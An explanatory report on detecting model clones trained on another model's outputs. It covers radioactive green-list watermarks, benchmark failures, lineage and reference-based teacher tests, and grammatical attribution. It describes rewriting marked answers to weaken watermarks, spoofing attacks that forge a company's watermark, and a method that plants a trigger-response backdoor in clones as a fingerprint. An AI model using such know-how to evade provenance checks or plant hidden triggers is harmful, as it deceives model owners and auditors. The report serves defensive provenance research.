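An owner can put a provenance signal in the victim's answers, a mark that should be detectable in any model trained on them. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for this using a common kind of watermark. Before the victim chooses each token, a secret key and the preceding few tokens determine a random "green list" containing a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary. The owner adds $\delta$ to the logits of all green tokens, making them more likely.

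Sander and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.25$ and $\delta = 3$. If the green tokens would otherwise have a combined probability of 25%, the bias raises it to

$$\frac{0.25\,e^{3}}{0.25\,e^{3} + 0.75} \approx 87\%$$

The bias has little effect where only one continuation makes sense. The list changes with the preceding tokens, so the watermark doesn't favour the same words everywhere.

To test a suspect model, the owner has it predict $N$ tokens, recomputes the green lists with the key, and counts how many predictions are green. If the suspect never learned from marked text, its choices should have nothing to do with the secret lists. The number of green tokens, $X$, then follows a binomial distribution, and the p-value for an observed count $s$ is

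$$p = \Pr(X \ge s), \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(N, \gamma)$$

In 10,000 tokens, chance would produce about 2,500 green ones, and a count of 2,550 would not be unusual (p-value about 0.13). But if the share stayed at 25.5% over a million tokens, the p-value would be below $10^{-30}$. A clone may inherit only a faint bias, so Sander and colleagues scored up to millions of tokens.

The calculation assumes that each token is an independent draw, which repeated phrases would violate. A phrase that appears a thousand times and happens to end in a green token should count only once. A clean model can also produce green tokens without having trained on any, by copying marked text from its prompt. Sander and colleagues therefore count each combination of preceding tokens and prediction only once, and skip those whose preceding tokens already appeared in the prompt.

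In one experiment, Llama-2-chat-7B wrote 100,000 instruction-answer pairs, and another Llama model was trained on them. When only 5% of the pairs carried a watermark, a test for traces of it in the second model still gave a p-value below $10^{-5}$. This version of the test required the suspect model's token probabilities, because the owner ran watermarked text through the model and scored its prediction at each position. An owner who sees only the suspect model's text can run a weaker version.

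The test becomes much stronger if the owner knows which answers the suspect's developer collected, which good account records can help establish. The p-value averaged about $10^{-6}$ when 0.1% of the owner's candidate answers had been in the training data, and fell below $10^{-30}$ when 10% had.

Other watermarks can also pass to a student. *TextSeal* (2026) reports clear detection of three kinds after students trained on marked reasoning, with a p-value of $3.7 \times 10^{-110}$ in the strongest case. One of the three was Google DeepMind's SynthID. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID in which the key replaces the random numbers that settle close choices between words. Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with the EU's rules on labelling AI-generated text, and its value for catching clones is unproven.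 Anthropic says that code generally carries less of the watermark because it often has to be exact, and coding was one of the main skills that the companies Anthropic accused had sought.

Even scores can carry a mark. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) reports that a student trained only on an evaluator's scores picked up a detectable pattern in the form of its answers and the strategies it used to solve problems. The pattern was still detectable after further training, though deliberate attempts to remove it made it weaker. This could matter where a company uses another firm's model to grade answers, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did.

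### When the marks did not survive

Liu and colleagues got much worse results when they tested three provenance methods on clones of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, each trained on 1,000 answers. The p-values for the green-list watermark were as follows.

| Attack | Clone trained on unmarked answers | Clone trained on marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| SODA | 0.028 | 0.177 |
| QEDKS | $2.6 \times 10^{-8}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$ |

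At the usual 5% threshold, the test would flag two of the three clones that were not exposed to the watermark, but only one of the three that were. The QEDKS result is especially worrying because its p-value of $2.6 \times 10^{-8}$ looks conclusive even though the clone was unmarked. Something other than the watermark must have produced it, perhaps a breach of the independence assumption, but Liu and colleagues don't identify the cause. Before trusting such a p-value, an owner should run the same test on models known to be unmarked and with keys that nobody used.

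Weaker settings may partly explain why the mark was not detected in the other two clones. Liu and colleagues used $\delta = 2$, which would raise the green share from 25% to 71% instead of 87%. Their green lists also depended on more of the preceding text, so each list applied in fewer places. Sander and colleagues trained for 3,000 steps, but with SeqKD's settings, 1,000 answers allow only about 31 updates to the clone's weights, which gives it little chance to inherit the mark.

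Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) designed a mark to survive training in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*. Like antidistillation sampling, their method uses a stand-in for the clone, but it favours the tokens that should make the mark easiest to detect later. They report stronger detection than earlier methods in mathematics, dialogue and code, even when the owner doesn't know the clone's architecture. However, in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, the method left no detectable signal in any of the three clones. The scores for GINSEW, which hides a repeating wave in the victim's probabilities, were all practically zero, with or without the mark.

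Liu and colleagues also trained SeqKD clones on rewritten versions of the marked answers. Rewriting moved the green-list scores closer to those of an unmarked clone, but fidelity fell from about 0.38 to 0.17 with one rewriting method and 0.09 with the other. The mark had not been clearly detectable before rewriting, so the result doesn't show whether a mark that had transferred well would survive rewriting.

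Ma and colleagues rewrite the victim's reasoning so that a clone learns to respond to a chosen trigger with a chosen target. The owner can then check for this response directly instead of counting tokens. Ma and colleagues report almost no false alarms with few test queries. They also argue that marks based on token statistics raise enough false alarms that a copier can plausibly deny copying, and the unmarked clones in Liu and colleagues' results support that concern.

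### Lineage checks and family resemblance

Liu and colleagues also tested DuFFin, which is meant to show that a suspect model derives from the victim even if the victim's answers carry no watermark. They gave each model the same 508 multiple-choice questions and measured how often it chose the same option as the victim, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

| Model | Relation to the victim | Agreement with the victim |
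|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Same family, not a clone | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Previous generation, not a clone | 54.7% |
| QEDKS clone | Trained on its answers | 46.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Unrelated | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Same family, base of all three clones | 27.8% |
| SODA clone | Trained on its answers | 25.4% |
| SeqKD clone | Trained on its answers | 25.2% |

A random clone scored higher than a random control in only 16.7% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. An owner who accused the highest-scoring model would have picked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary member of the victim's family. The two models differ in size, so they resembled each other without sharing weights. A suspect fine-tuned from the victim's exact base could look even more suspicious.

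Two of the clones agreed with the victim slightly less often than their base did, so cloning had evidently taught them little about how the victim answers these questions. None of the three descends from the victim's weights, so a strict test of descent should have been negative for all of them. DuFFin failed here as a test for clones, but that is little evidence of how well it would recognise a stolen and modified checkpoint.

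### Comparing the suspect with a reference model

One way to allow for family resemblance is to measure it and subtract it. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, published in July 2026, compares the suspect with a reference model, ideally an earlier version of the suspect that had not trained on the teacher's answers. Let $\ell_S$ and $\ell_R$ be the average loss per token of the suspect and the reference on an answer written by a candidate teacher $T$. The score is

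$$f(T) = \ell_R - \ell_S$$

For example, suppose the suspect's loss is 0.60 on model A's answers and 0.50 on model B's, while the reference's losses are 0.90 and 0.55. The suspect's loss is lower than the reference's by 0.30 on A's answers but by only 0.05 on B's, so A is more likely to be the teacher. The suspect's losses alone would suggest B, but B's answers may simply be easier to predict.

In a controlled test, the method identified the right teacher out of four candidates for all 19 students. Using the suspect's raw likelihood alone usually gave the wrong teacher. The method also identified DeepSeek-R1 among ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from its answers. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. The tester needs the suspect's token probabilities, so the method works best when the suspect's weights are public.

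The researchers also varied the reference for students built on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

| Reference model | Right teacher named, when it was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Right teacher named, when it was GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (the student's own base) | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 0% |

A close relative of the student's base was as good a reference as the base itself, provided that it was also instruction-tuned. Subtracting a reference without instruction tuning leaves in everything the student's base learned from that tuning, which probably obscured the signal from GPT-OSS. An investigator therefore needs to know roughly which base the suspect started from, much as an attacker benefits from knowing the victim's base.

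Deciding whether any candidate is the teacher is harder than choosing the most likely one. The researchers set a threshold for how far the top candidate must lead the second, and included cases where the true teacher was removed from the candidate list. Accuracy was 83% on students not used to set the threshold. It fell to 61% when the teacher was also new, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In five of 19 cases where a new teacher was removed from the list, the test wrongly identified one of the remaining models as the teacher, with a statistically significant result.

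Hidden reasoning is an even bigger obstacle. The test's accuracy on DeepSeek-R1's students fell from 100% to zero when it used R1's final answers without the reasoning. Customers of many commercial models see only a summary of the reasoning, so the method may fail to identify the teachers whose owners most want to protect them.

The researchers also examined models whose teachers are unknown. DeepSeek-R1 was the leading candidate teacher for QwQ-32B, which came out two months after R1, with an earlier QwQ as the reference. For R1, OpenAI's o1 and an earlier QwQ ranked near the top. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the leading candidates were R1 and QwQ. This last result does not show that OpenAI copied its competitors, because the researchers had no suitable reference and used GPT-2 XL, a much older model, and because R1 and QwQ may themselves have learned from o1. The researchers, one of whom works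 at OpenAI, call these results preliminary.

### Tracing a teacher by its grammar

Investigators who can see only a suspect model's text have to look for evidence of copying in the text itself. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on the outputs of five larger models and tried to identify the teacher from each student's output. Measures of similarity between the texts did little better than chance. Comparing how predictable the student's text was under each teacher model also failed. For instance, summaries of film reviews by Gemma's own student were less predictable under Gemma than those by other students.

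Grammatical patterns worked better. The researchers labelled each word by its part of speech and looked for common sequences of four, such as article, adjective, noun, preposition ("a detailed account of"). A simple classifier using these patterns was right 51% to 71% of the time across seven datasets, compared with 20% expected by chance. Every student started from GPT-2, so differences between their bases can't explain this result, but the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on students with different bases.

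*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports better results from text alone. Its method identified the documented teacher of every tested model descended from DeepSeek-R1's students, even after other groups had trained those models further.

But Wadhwa and colleagues' classifier always chooses one of its five candidate teachers, so it gives a wrong answer when the real teacher isn't among them. They also warn that teachers trained on the same data may share grammatical patterns, which would make them harder to tell apart.

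### What a positive result can prove

A p-value of one in a million means that a result at least this strong would occur about once in a million tests if the suspect had not learned from marked text and all the test's assumptions held. It is not the probability that the suspect is innocent. A positive result may instead come from a failed assumption, as apparently happened with the unmarked QEDKS clone. Testing many models also makes a false match more likely.

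Even a correct result does not show how the developer obtained the answers. People post chatbot conversations online, and Sander and colleagues mention that crowd workers may use ChatGPT for tasks that others assume humans did. A developer could therefore train on marked text without querying the victim or knowing where the text came from. Anthropic says its own watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved with a text at some point. The answers may also have passed through another model first. If one model writes the training data and a second rewrites it, the reference-based method's creators don't know which of the two their test would identify.

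Attackers can also forge evidence. *SoK* (Dang, Lai and colleagues, 2025), a review of watermarks for language models, describes spoofing attacks that produce text which falsely appears to carry a company's watermark. It reports that these attacks work only against some watermarks and usually take many queries. The review concluded that watermarks were not ready for deployment, mainly because they reduced the quality of the output. Anthropic reports no such loss in its internal tests of the newer method.

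The accuser may be dishonest too. If the evidence is a set of planted wrong answers, an accuser could find questions that the suspect model already gets wrong and claim to have planted those mistakes. This would be harder if the accuser had to lodge a list of the planted answers with a third party before the suspect model appeared.

If the victim has a public base, a fair test should also compare the victim with other models fine-tuned from that base. Suppose a suspect gives the same answers as the victim on 80% of the test questions. If independent models with the same base agree with the victim on 76% to 82%, the suspect's 80% is no evidence of copying. Subtracting the base's own score, as the reference-based method does, removes much of this resemblance, but it can't remove similarities that come from fine-tuning both models on the same public dataset.
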